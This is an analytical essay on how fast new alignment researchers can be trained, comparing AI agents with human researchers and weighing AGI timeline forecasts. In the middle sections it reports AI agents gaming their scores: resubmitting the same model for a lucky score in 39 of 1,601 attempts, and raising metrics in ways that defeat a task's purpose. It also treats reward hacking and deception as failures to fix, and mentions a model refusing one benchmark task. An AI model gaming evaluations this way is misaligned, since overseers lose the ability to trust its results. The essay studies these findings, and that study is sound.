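Alignment researchers could still need longer than biologists to learn to choose good projects, even when each project is quick. A biologist can often find out whether an experiment worked, and other laboratories may repeat it. Alignment researchers get less of this feedback if Kidd is right that their field has little ground truth. One participant in an online discussion guessed in 2023 that the best junior alignment researchers could lead teams after a year or two. Nanda and Conmy, both early entrants, took up to about four years. A typical τ of three years looks optimistic, though not absurd for people who enter with research experience.

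The share of trainees who become leads transfers even less well. A professor may train 20 doctoral students over a career, but if the number of professorships stays the same, on average only one of them can become a professor, though the other 19 may be capable of running a laboratory. A growing field has more openings, so a larger share can lead. If funding for alignment stopped growing, p would fall even if training improved.

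### What nobody has measured

Nobody has published a count of alignment research leads, so the model has no starting value. Nobody has measured what share of trainees become leads, how long they take, or how many leads stop supervising each year. The figures for fellows per mentor are solid for MATS, but they cover only that program and omit the people many leads also train at work. The most important gap may be how p changes when a mentor takes on a third or fourth fellow, since this determines whether the field can grow faster by giving its current supervisors more fellows.

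MATS could estimate several of these numbers from its own records. Matching its list of fellows against its list of mentors would show, for each program, what share of fellows became mentors, as Conmy did, and how long after starting they first supervised someone. Not every mentor is a research lead, and some leads never mentor at MATS, but a few hours' work would produce better values for p and τ than any now available.

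## Experiments comparing AI systems with human alignment researchers

The growth model includes only people, but AI agents can now do some of the work that newcomers spend their first year or two learning. If an agent can design and run experiments for a few dollars an hour, a project has less need for someone newly trained to do so, however quickly they learned. Across four comparisons published between August and November 2026, AI systems beat experienced researchers when a program could score the results, but did much worse at judging research proposals and at the everyday work of a research organization.

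### Fixing failures that benchmarks can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures of language models to fix. The failures included deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, in which a model gives up a true answer because the user disagrees. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a way to retrain a small open model, trained it for about half an hour, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. The score measured what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed. Agents could read one another's results but not the test questions, and a method earned no credit if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

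The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how success is measured). These methods also beat the original model on benchmarks the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap for deception and the humans closed 20 percent. The 20 percent seems to be an average of the human ideas. The first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can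 Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that the best human idea closed more than half of the gap.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents scored roughly 150 methods per failure, and only their best one counted. Anyone who could test 150 ideas would probably beat their own first guess. The experiment therefore shows that agents can search for a fix cheaply, at about $4 an hour each, but not that they have better ideas than people.

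In a second comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and 30 from ideas the agents chose. The two sets did about equally well. This is more worrying for contributors than the first comparison, because a person who suggests where to start on problems like these may not measurably improve the results.

Agents had already done well on a less routine problem, training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. That problem also had a score for the agents to raise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000.

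### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models and human experts decide which experiments to run, separately from how well they program. The model or expert describes an experiment in words, and the same coding agent writes the code for every participant, runs it on a single processor and reports the results. The model or expert then designs the next experiment, and this repeats until the run has used 40 hours of processor time. The eight tasks come from AI research in general, ranging from choosing training data to making models resist adversarial prompts, and only some concern alignment.

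Jaffe and Sherburn compare how efficiently human experts and AI models use computing time. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about their task's field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the standard.

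Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks. The comparison probably favors the humans, because the model's figure averages six runs per task and the humans' figure uses only the best attempt. The model cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for the humans. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although their final scores have risen much more slowly.

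The human experts still did some things better than Claude Fable 5.1. The strongest first measured how much results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. The model rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, and a newcomer who learned by copying it could pick up the same bad habit.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label 540 of the AI systems' final submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had no new components either, so 40 hours on one processor may be too little for anyone to invent much. The test also gave everyone the research problem, so it covers only experimental design.

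### Judging proposals and doing open-ended work

Researchers usually choose a problem by comparing proposals before anyone knows how they will turn out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could do this for AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had confidently scored at least two points apart. Models had to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

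Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, narrowly better than chance, and no other model was clearly better than chance.

The 77 percent figure overstates how consistent people are, because it covers only pairs with a clear favorite. Before any discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better just 53 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement came from carelessness, since they had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and sometimes misread the text. But they also disagreed about how well techniques would generalize and how to weigh importance against tractability. If mentors disagree this often about real projects, their fellows will learn taste from contradictory examples. Mentors may disagree less often, though, because real projects probably differ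 more in quality than these proposals, which had already passed several rounds of filtering.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran a broader test based on its own staff's regular work, which includes planning research projects and graphic design. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covered six models, including the successors to both. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would.

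On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. A draft that scores 82 percent can save an experienced employee a lot of time, but it is less useful to a beginner who can't tell which parts are wrong. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so a beginner can't rely on them to find the faults.

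### Why models do well on some tests and badly on others

The simplest explanation is that models do well when they can measure their progress. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by rewriting four of their tasks so that the model did not know how its work would be scored and received no scores along the way. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts did not attempt the harder versions and might have done worse on them too.

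Scores also let an agent make up for poor judgment by trying many methods. If it can test 150 of them, it doesn't need to know in advance which will work. Nobody can carry out 150 four-month research projects to find the best proposal, so whoever chooses among them has to predict which is best.

*TASTE* measures agreement with people, not whether a project would succeed, so its results alone can't rule out that the models judged proposals well and the researchers judged them badly. The models' mistakes make this unlikely. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

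These results largely follow Neel Nanda's ordering of research skills from fastest to slowest feedback. Fast feedback probably helps models for the same reason it helps people. If so, AI is replacing the skills newcomers learn first and leaving those that take longest to learn.

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), alignment researcher David Demitri Africa predicted a similar order. He expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months, but didn't expect it to replace people within 18 months at turning vague concerns into precise questions or deciding which directions matter. He concluded that the field should stop funding people mainly to carry out experiments. His forecast rests partly on private conversations, and he called the evidence on formulating questions thin. *TASTE* has since provided some support for his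 view of judgment. But experimental design also looked like a matter of taste, and the best models went from well below expert level in that area to above it in about a year.

People also have to check what agents produce. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Unintentional errors may be harder to catch. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

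Even researchers find it difficult to check the work of AI agents. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated projects at Arcadia Impact, an organization that supports AI safety work. Each run generated a couple of hundred batches of code changes, described in dense jargon, and researchers who read the logs often got the wrong impression. The agents also tended to raise a score in ways that didn't serve the purpose of the task. Newcomers could help by noticing this, but only if they understood that purpose better than the agents did.

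### Whether the human groups resemble newcomers

None of the four comparisons included beginners.

| Comparison | People | Experience | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 28 safety researchers | At least 1 year in the field, 2.5 on average | AI, with many more attempts |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | 24 AI experts | Research directly related to their task | Best AI model |
| Baig and colleagues | 10 safety researchers | 6 months to 4 years in the field | People |
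| Hong | Epoch's standard for employees | Good enough for Epoch to employ | People |

If AI systems can beat experts at choosing experiments, they can presumably beat most newcomers too. The results that favor people are harder to apply to newcomers. Epoch's standard is what it wants from its staff, and many newcomers would also fall short of it. Newcomers might also be no better than the models at judging proposals.

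The researchers in *TASTE* were the closest to newcomers. They came from MATS and Constellation, and the least experienced had spent only six months in AI safety. This suggests that people can learn to judge proposals better than current models do fairly early in their careers. But the study included only ten researchers, too few to show how judgment improves with experience, and someone with six months in the field may have done years of research elsewhere.

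All four studies also compared AI systems with people, but most newcomers will work alongside AI. A beginner with an agent could do better than either alone, or could accept the agent's mistakes and do worse than an expert with no agent.

### Whether AI help slows learning

AI help can make people more productive while teaching them less. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete a task using a Python library that none of them knew, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

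The engineers with the assistant scored 50 percent on average, and the others scored 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Engineers with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For a learner, that isn't worth the lower score, particularly since people need to be good at debugging to check an agent's code.

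People who had the assistant write their code learned little, while those who asked about concepts, or asked for explanations along with code, scored about as well as people without AI. This fits Nanda's advice to write your own code and use the model as a tutor. However, Shen and Tamkin didn't assign people to use the assistant in these ways, so the engineers who asked these questions may already have been more eager to learn.

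The experiment lasted a single session and tested people immediately afterwards. It can't show whether the gap would persist over a year or matter for someone who always has an assistant. The assistant was a chatbot that answered questions. Agents that finish whole tasks leave the learner less to do, so they could plausibly widen the gap.

Nobody appears to have run a trial like Shen and Tamkin's on research taste. Nanda's impression that recent fellows are better, partly because of language models, doesn't contradict their result, since he sees fellows working with their tools and Shen and Tamkin took the tools away. A fellow could write a better paper than last year's fellows while understanding less of the code behind it.

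### Which milestones AI may move

AI most clearly shortens the time new researchers take to publish a first result. Agents can write the code, run the experiments and suggest what to try next, which is most of the work in a modest empirical project. But as papers become easier to produce, they will be weaker evidence that the author can do research.

AI agents could shorten or lengthen the time a new researcher takes to make a first useful contribution. Newcomers can build a working experiment sooner with agents, but a project with good agents needs less help raising benchmark scores. It still needs people to design the benchmarks and catch results that are too good to be true. Someone who already knows how to do careful science may therefore be useful almost immediately, while someone who has only learned to train models may take longer than before.

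The agents in these studies succeeded at choosing and running experiments, which makes employers' forecast of fewer junior jobs more credible. New researchers may therefore take longer to get a first paid job, though none of the studies measured hiring.

Finishing projects faster with AI agents should help newcomers become independent if they choose the question, predict each result and work out why any predictions were wrong. Newcomers who let the agents make the decisions may finish just as many projects but learn little from them.

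AI seems least likely to shorten the time researchers take to learn to lead others. The models are weakest at choosing between research directions, and no one has tested whether they can teach people to do it.

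## Do new researchers arrive too late if AGI comes before 2030?

Some forecasters now expect AI to overtake human researchers in 2027. Training takes two or three years, so most people who start today could not finish before then. Others give dates in the 2030s. The dates differ partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they are forecasting different things.

### The newest forecasts

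The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that all six of them expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. AI reaches this milestone when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

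Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given the milestone a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group changed its view because of METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and a guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If METR is right, events are five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario of a rapid rise to superintelligence that made the group well known. In August, the group had judged that events were moving only 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario.

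METR gives only a loose estimate and would not be surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modeling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the conclusion.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved in both directions. His median for AGI was 2027 when *AI 2027* came out, according to Luisa Rodriguez's introduction to her 80,000 Hours interview with him. In September 2025 he told her it was 2029, with a 10 to 20 percent chance of a long plateau. By April 2026 his forecasts were getting shorter again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.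 The group defines AGI much more strictly, as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The August update from the AI Futures Project included a simple model that takes how many times faster AI makes software engineers, subtracts one, and doubles the result at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the doubling time was five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. But an earlier METR experiment had found speedups as low as 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought these were underestimates. If the true figure in August was 1.1, the same calculation gives October 2029, 17 months later.

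Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In January 2026, Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that forecasters on Metaculus gave "strong AGI" a 20 percent chance by 2028 and a median date of mid-2033. He thought the only requirement in the question that mattered much was a two-hour test in which judges try to tell the AI from a person. He also cited an average of 2030 across several forecasting platforms and said he wouldn't bet against it.

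In July 2026, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, told Wiblin that his median forecast for "transformative AI" was 2038, though he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. He defined it as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. He chose this definition because he thinks alignment must be solved before such AI arrives.

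| Forecast | Date made | Milestone | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, cited by Kidd | January 2026 | Strong AGI, mainly a two-hour test of passing for human | 20% by 2028, median mid-2033 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Ord | July 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by 2035 |
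| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The Metaculus figures and Ord's median are older than METR's estimate, so they may be out of date. Forecasts have recently moved mostly toward earlier dates. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin said his forecast had shortened by about a year since January. He thought fully automated AI research was imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028. He also quoted Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher working for the US government, who had written in March that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published on November 19, Croxton (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

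Wiblin nevertheless thought there was a very real chance that the transition would last until the mid-2030s. Nobody knows how many of a researcher's skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without help. Training on problems with checkable answers may not carry over well to messier work, and a company that automated all its research might still have to wait for computing power. He also pointed out that by 2030 the AI industry will be buying a huge fraction of the world's chips, so it won't be able to grow as quickly by taking chips from other uses. If he is right and AGI doesn't arrive before 2030, it could take much longer.

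None of these milestones marks exactly when human alignment researchers stop being useful. A company might prefer AI researchers alone to human researchers alone and still do best with both. But an Automated Coder could take over much of a junior researcher's job well before AGI. The forecasts from August onward also assume that companies go as fast as they can. Governments or companies could slow down, which would give newcomers more time.

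### How much working time is left

Suppose that someone starts preparing in December 2026, that AGI is certain to arrive within three years, and that it is equally likely to come at any moment in that time. Suppose also that AGI ends the person's useful work. If the training lag is L years, the chance that AGI arrives after training ends is (3 − L)/3. When it does, the person has on average half of the remaining time, or (3 − L)/2 years, in which to work. Multiplying the two gives the expected working time:

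(3 − L)²/6 years

Someone who could start work immediately would have a year and a half. A nine-month lag leaves about ten months, a two-year lag leaves about two months, and a three-year lag leaves nothing.

Delays therefore substantially reduce the time a new researcher can expect to work before AGI. If the person with a nine-month lag misses a place in a fellowship and has to wait four months for the next round, their expected working time falls from ten months to a little over seven. The drop is less than four months because a researcher loses a month of work to each month of delay only if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

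The results look very different if AGI might come later. The table below spreads part of the probability evenly over the three years before 2030 and the rest evenly over the ten years after that.

| Training lag | Certain before 2030 | 90% before 2030 | 60% before 2030 | 30% before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 years | 2.2 years | 4.1 years | 6.1 years |
| 9 months | 0.84 years | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 5.3 years |
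| 2 years | 0.17 years | 0.75 years | 2.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 3 years | 0 | 0.5 years | 2.0 years | 3.5 years |
| 5 years | 0 | 0.32 years | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |

The last column has a median of late 2032, close to the Metaculus figure Kidd cited. The 60 percent column uses the probability Halstead gave in August for an Automated Coder, which is an easier milestone than AGI. Real forecasts are less simple than these, and stopping at 2040 leaves out the chance that AGI comes later.

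New researchers with long lags get most of their expected working time from scenarios where AGI comes in 2030 or later. Even if there is a 90 percent chance of AGI before 2030, someone with a two-year lag gets four fifths of their expected time from the remaining 10 percent. Whether they should start therefore depends much more on how likely AGI is to hold off until the 2030s than on when it might come before then.

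Kidd argued on The Cognitive Revolution that early scenarios deserve extra weight, because an early AGI would leave less time for research and policy and so might be more dangerous. With a 60 percent chance of AGI before 2030, someone with a nine-month lag can expect half a year of work in the early scenarios and 2.9 years in the later ones. The early scenarios matter more to this person if a year of work in them is worth at least six times as much as a year in the later ones. For someone with a two-year lag, it would have to be worth 24 times as much. A factor of six seems possible, since fewer people will have had time to work on the problem if AGI comes early, but a factor of 24 is harder to believe.

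The calculation is least encouraging for anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's dates and thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher will make human researchers unnecessary. If that AI were certain to arrive in 2027, with every day equally likely, a nine-month lag would leave new researchers an average of 11 days to work before it arrived.

### The case that it is too late to start

The formula counts work done right up to the day AGI arrives, even though research takes time to be put to use. Other researchers have to read about a new method, test it and adapt it to the latest models before a company can redesign its safeguards around it. If that takes six months, everyone's work from the last six months before AGI comes too late. In the example where AGI is certain before 2030, this delay cuts the expected useful time from ten months to six for a nine-month lag, and from two months to two weeks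 for a two-year lag.

Early results are also worth more because other people have more time to build on them. A good test for deception can influence two years of experiments if it is published in 2027, but almost none if it is published in late 2029. Newcomers are unlikely to produce anything so useful in their first months, when it would be most valuable.

Training new researchers takes time from people who are already productive. Suppose a mentor spends five hours a week meeting a fellow, reading drafts, answering questions and thinking about the project. Over 12 weeks that is 60 hours, or about a week and a half of full-time work. The mentor gains if the fellow's 12 weeks of work are worth more than those 60 hours, which seems likely for most people who get into MATS. A weaker applicant who needed 15 hours a week would take up four and a half weeks of the mentor's time, and might well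 leave the project worse off.

Mentoring a fellow would be worth the time if AGI were decades away, because the fellow could work for another 30 years. With only three years left, the fellow's work might never make up for the time the mentor spent. Mentors can also use that time to supervise AI agents. Agents' work needs checking too, but a mentor can start an agent in minutes, without a selection process or a three-month commitment.

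Finally, AI may soon do the work that newcomers are training for. Agents already beat experienced researchers at fixing alignment failures when a program can score the results. If people can buy a year's worth of such experiments in 2028 for a few thousand dollars, a newcomer who spends 2027 learning to run them has prepared for a job that is disappearing, and the experiments they run before then may save the field very little. This objection is stronger than the shortage of working time. It would apply even if AGI came in 2035, because agents can take over running experiments before they can do everything a researcher does.

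### Reasons to start anyway

The forecasts could easily be wrong. Someone who believed *AI 2027* when it came out could have decided that two years of training was pointless. They might have changed their mind by September 2025, when Kokotajlo's median had moved later, to 2029, and they would have had to change it again by November 2026, when it had moved back. The forecasts shifted by two years and back in less time than it takes to train a researcher, so they are a poor basis for an irreversible decision.

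AGI could come sooner than expected, so uncertainty about its date isn't automatically a reason for optimism. But a late arrival can add more to a newcomer's working time than an early one can take away. If AGI comes a year early, someone with a two-year lag can lose at most the few months of work they were expecting, whereas they gain ten years if it comes ten years late. Ord warned in his interview with Wiblin that broad uncertainty doesn't let people pick whichever date is most convenient. A newcomer who hopes to contribute only after 2030 has a plan that depends on AGI coming late.

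People also do useful work before their training ends, so counting only what they do after two years underestimates those who join a fellowship in the first year. Suppose a newcomer is half as productive as a trained researcher after nine months and fully productive after two years. If AGI is certain to arrive before 2030, their expected output equals six months of full-time work by a trained researcher, compared with two months if nothing counts until the two years are over.

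Newcomers don't have to commit to the whole path at once. Someone who starts now and prepares for nine months will finish in September 2027. By then they will know whether the forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 still look right, and have a better idea of whether they are good at research. If AI progress has slowed, they can plan for the 2030s. If it hasn't, they will have lost nine months, but they will probably have learned some things that are useful in other jobs.

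In a discussion with Wiblin, Ord accepted that work aimed at early scenarios has advantages. It tends to be more concrete and more neglected, and it prepares for AI that arrives when society is least ready. But he rejected the idea that everyone should work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. He wanted people to specialize, so that the field as a whole prepares for both early and late AGI. If every funder stopped paying to train newcomers now because AGI might come in 2028, and it came in 2036, the field would have gained hardly any researchers in over nine years.

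Specialization suits alignment research because people differ so much in how long they need to prepare for their roles. An engineer who can be useful in two months should probably work on problems that matter if AGI comes soon, and leave ten-year projects to someone who will need five years to become a research lead.

A deliberate slowdown would also help people who start now. Wiblin noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all called for the ability to coordinate a pause if the evidence showed it was necessary. If governments and companies delayed AGI by two years, someone with a two-year lag would benefit more than almost anyone. In the example where AGI is certain before 2030, moving every possible arrival date back by two years would raise their expected working time from two months to a year and a half, unless the pause also reduced the need for their work.

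All these replies assume that human work done before AGI will still matter when AI can do most of the research. That depends on how human and AI work combine.

### Additive and multiplicative views

People sometimes argue that most of the important safety work will happen just before superintelligence, when AI systems do the research, and that what humans do now is marginal. The online post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* traces this argument to an assumption about how human and AI research combine. In the additive view, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, humans do some of it and AI does the rest, and it doesn't matter who does which part.

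In the multiplicative view, people increasingly direct AI systems as professors direct graduate students, and how much the AI achieves depends on how well those people choose problems and judge results. Any understanding that humans gain now therefore makes all later AI work more productive.

The choice between the additive and multiplicative views matters a lot. Suppose humans complete 600 years of alignment research before AI takes over most of the work. AI then adds a fixed amount of research in the additive view, but multiplies the humans' work in the multiplicative view.

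| View | What AI does | Total research | Added by one more year of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Adds 6,000 years | 6,600 years | 1 year |
| Additive | Adds 60,000 years | 60,600 years | 1 year |
| Multiplicative | Multiplies human work by 10 | 6,000 years | 10 years |
| Multiplicative | Multiplies human work by 100 | 60,000 years | 100 years |

In the additive view, a newcomer's year of work matters less as AI improves. It is about one part in 6,600 of the total when AI adds 6,000 years of work, and one part in 60,600 when AI adds 60,000. In the multiplicative view, it is always one part in 600, so a year of human work produces more as AI improves.

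Which view is right probably depends on the problem. When a program can score the results, AI agents seem to need little direction. Chen and colleagues' agents did about equally well whether they started from researchers' ideas or their own, which fits the additive view. Models are much worse at judging which research proposals are promising, so people who do this well could make the agents far more productive. That advantage would last only until models learned to judge proposals well.

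Another weakness of the multiplicative view is that not everyone who understands alignment will get to direct AI systems when it matters. If 50 senior researchers at a few companies make most of the decisions, making each of them slightly better may help more than training 500 people who never direct an AI system. A newcomer would then help mainly by publishing results that those 50 people use, or by spending years becoming one of them.

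One reader of the post raised a different objection, expecting human supervision to be the bottleneck only briefly. After that, companies would be held back by the risk of deploying powerful AI researchers they couldn't trust. The reader recommended work on monitoring and controlling AI systems, because progress would let everyone use stronger models at the same level of risk. Another participant replied that nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe well enough to know whether two plans are equally risky. The first reader answered that a safety team can still judge whether one plan worries it more than another.

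The same reader suggested which problems people should work on before AI takes over most research. Some must be solved before companies can use AI researchers safely. Others, such as conceptual questions and policy, will probably be hard for AI to speed up. A few might become easy for AI after several years of human groundwork. Someone with a two-year lag who expects AGI before 2030 can do little about this last group but could still help with the others.

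On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd made a related case for slow research. He said that much of the field's money and staff support a plan to build AI that speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research. If that works, AI might compress decades of planned research into a short period, so it is worth developing ideas now that humans alone would never have time to finish. He acknowledged that critics think the plan can't work, because any AI strong enough to help would already be dangerous. If Kidd is right, a newcomer's well-developed question could be valuable even if the newcomer never has time to answer it.

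The two views also call for different measures of a newcomer's prospects. In the additive view, a person's value depends on how much work they complete, so the right measure is expected working time. In the multiplicative view, much of their value depends on being ready when AI starts doing most of the research. If AGI is certain before 2030, the chance of finishing training before AGI arrives is 75 percent for someone with a nine-month lag and 33 percent for someone with a two-year lag. The second person's prospects look much less bleak by this measure than an expected two months of work would suggest.

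But being ready requires understanding the subject. Another reader of the post got useful answers from language models only on topics they almost understood already, because the first few answers were usually convincing but wrong. This reader warned that the models amplify incompetence as well as competence. A badly trained supervisor with a thousand agents could therefore produce a large number of persuasive mistakes.

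Newcomers may also struggle to build this understanding if they delegate too much. Ord told Wiblin that a researcher who gives a four-hour task to AI misses what they would have learned by doing it. Delegating the task gets more done before AGI, which matters in the additive view, but doing it by hand may make the person a better judge of AI research later, which matters more in the multiplicative view.

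### Contributors, future leads and experienced professionals

Contributors have the best chance of arriving in time. A strong software engineer who needs no extra training could start almost as soon as someone hires them. In the example where AGI is certain before 2030, they would have up to a year and a half of expected work, and the field has plenty of experiments for them to run. However, contributors also face the greatest risk of losing their work to AI, which may take it over before AGI arrives.

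Two years of training is much harder to justify for someone who only wants to run other people's experiments. Their deadline is closer to the arrival of the Automated Coder than to AGI. Halstead gave the Automated Coder a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030, and his group has since shortened its forecasts. This newcomer would have little time if AGI came early, and might not find a job even if it came late. They would do better to learn the parts of the work that agents do badly.

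Future research leads are in nearly the opposite position. If becoming a lead takes three years or more, someone starting now can't expect to lead anyone before an AGI that arrives in 2029. The case for starting now depends on scenarios where AGI comes later and on the work they do while training. With a 30 percent chance of AGI before 2030, even someone who needs five years can expect more than two years of work as a lead. They are also learning the skills that AI seems slowest to acquire, so the multiplicative view applies most strongly to them.

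A doctorate makes sense mainly for someone who thinks AGI has a substantial chance of arriving in the 2030s. It can still be useful if AGI comes sooner, because students can publish alignment research before they graduate. Spending three years on coursework and an unrelated topic to qualify for alignment research later is much riskier. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 should probably choose a supervisor who will let them start on alignment immediately, or skip the degree.

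Mentors who are confident that AGI will arrive within two years have the least reason to spend time training future leads. If AGI arrives later, the same few hours a week could produce someone who supervises others through the 2030s. Mentors who are unsure can favor fellows who are likely to help with the current project and could later lead, although few applicants meet both criteria.

Experienced people from other fields are probably the least likely to arrive too late. A senior machine-learning researcher already knows how to run projects and may need only a few months to learn what is different about alignment. An experienced manager needs even less technical training. Both also take up less of their colleagues' time, and a good research manager frees up mentors' time.

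For senior professionals, slow hiring may be a bigger problem than slow learning. One spent eight months in a single hiring process. If that person had been ready to work on the first day, and AGI were certain to arrive within three years and equally likely at any point in them, the wait would have cut their expected working time from 18 months to 11, a loss of 40 percent. Taking eight months to fill a post is inconsistent with expecting AGI before 2030.

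Experienced professionals may also stay useful for longer. Ord argued to Wiblin that even a superintelligent AI might resemble a brilliant new graduate, who lacks the relationships and practical experience that senior jobs require. He guessed that AI could take from six months to 20 years to acquire them, depending on the job. His argument applies better to running an organization or negotiating with a government than to designing experiments, which AI can practice quickly inside a data center. A former executive who joins a safety organization in 2027 could therefore still have work to do after AI has taken over most of the research.
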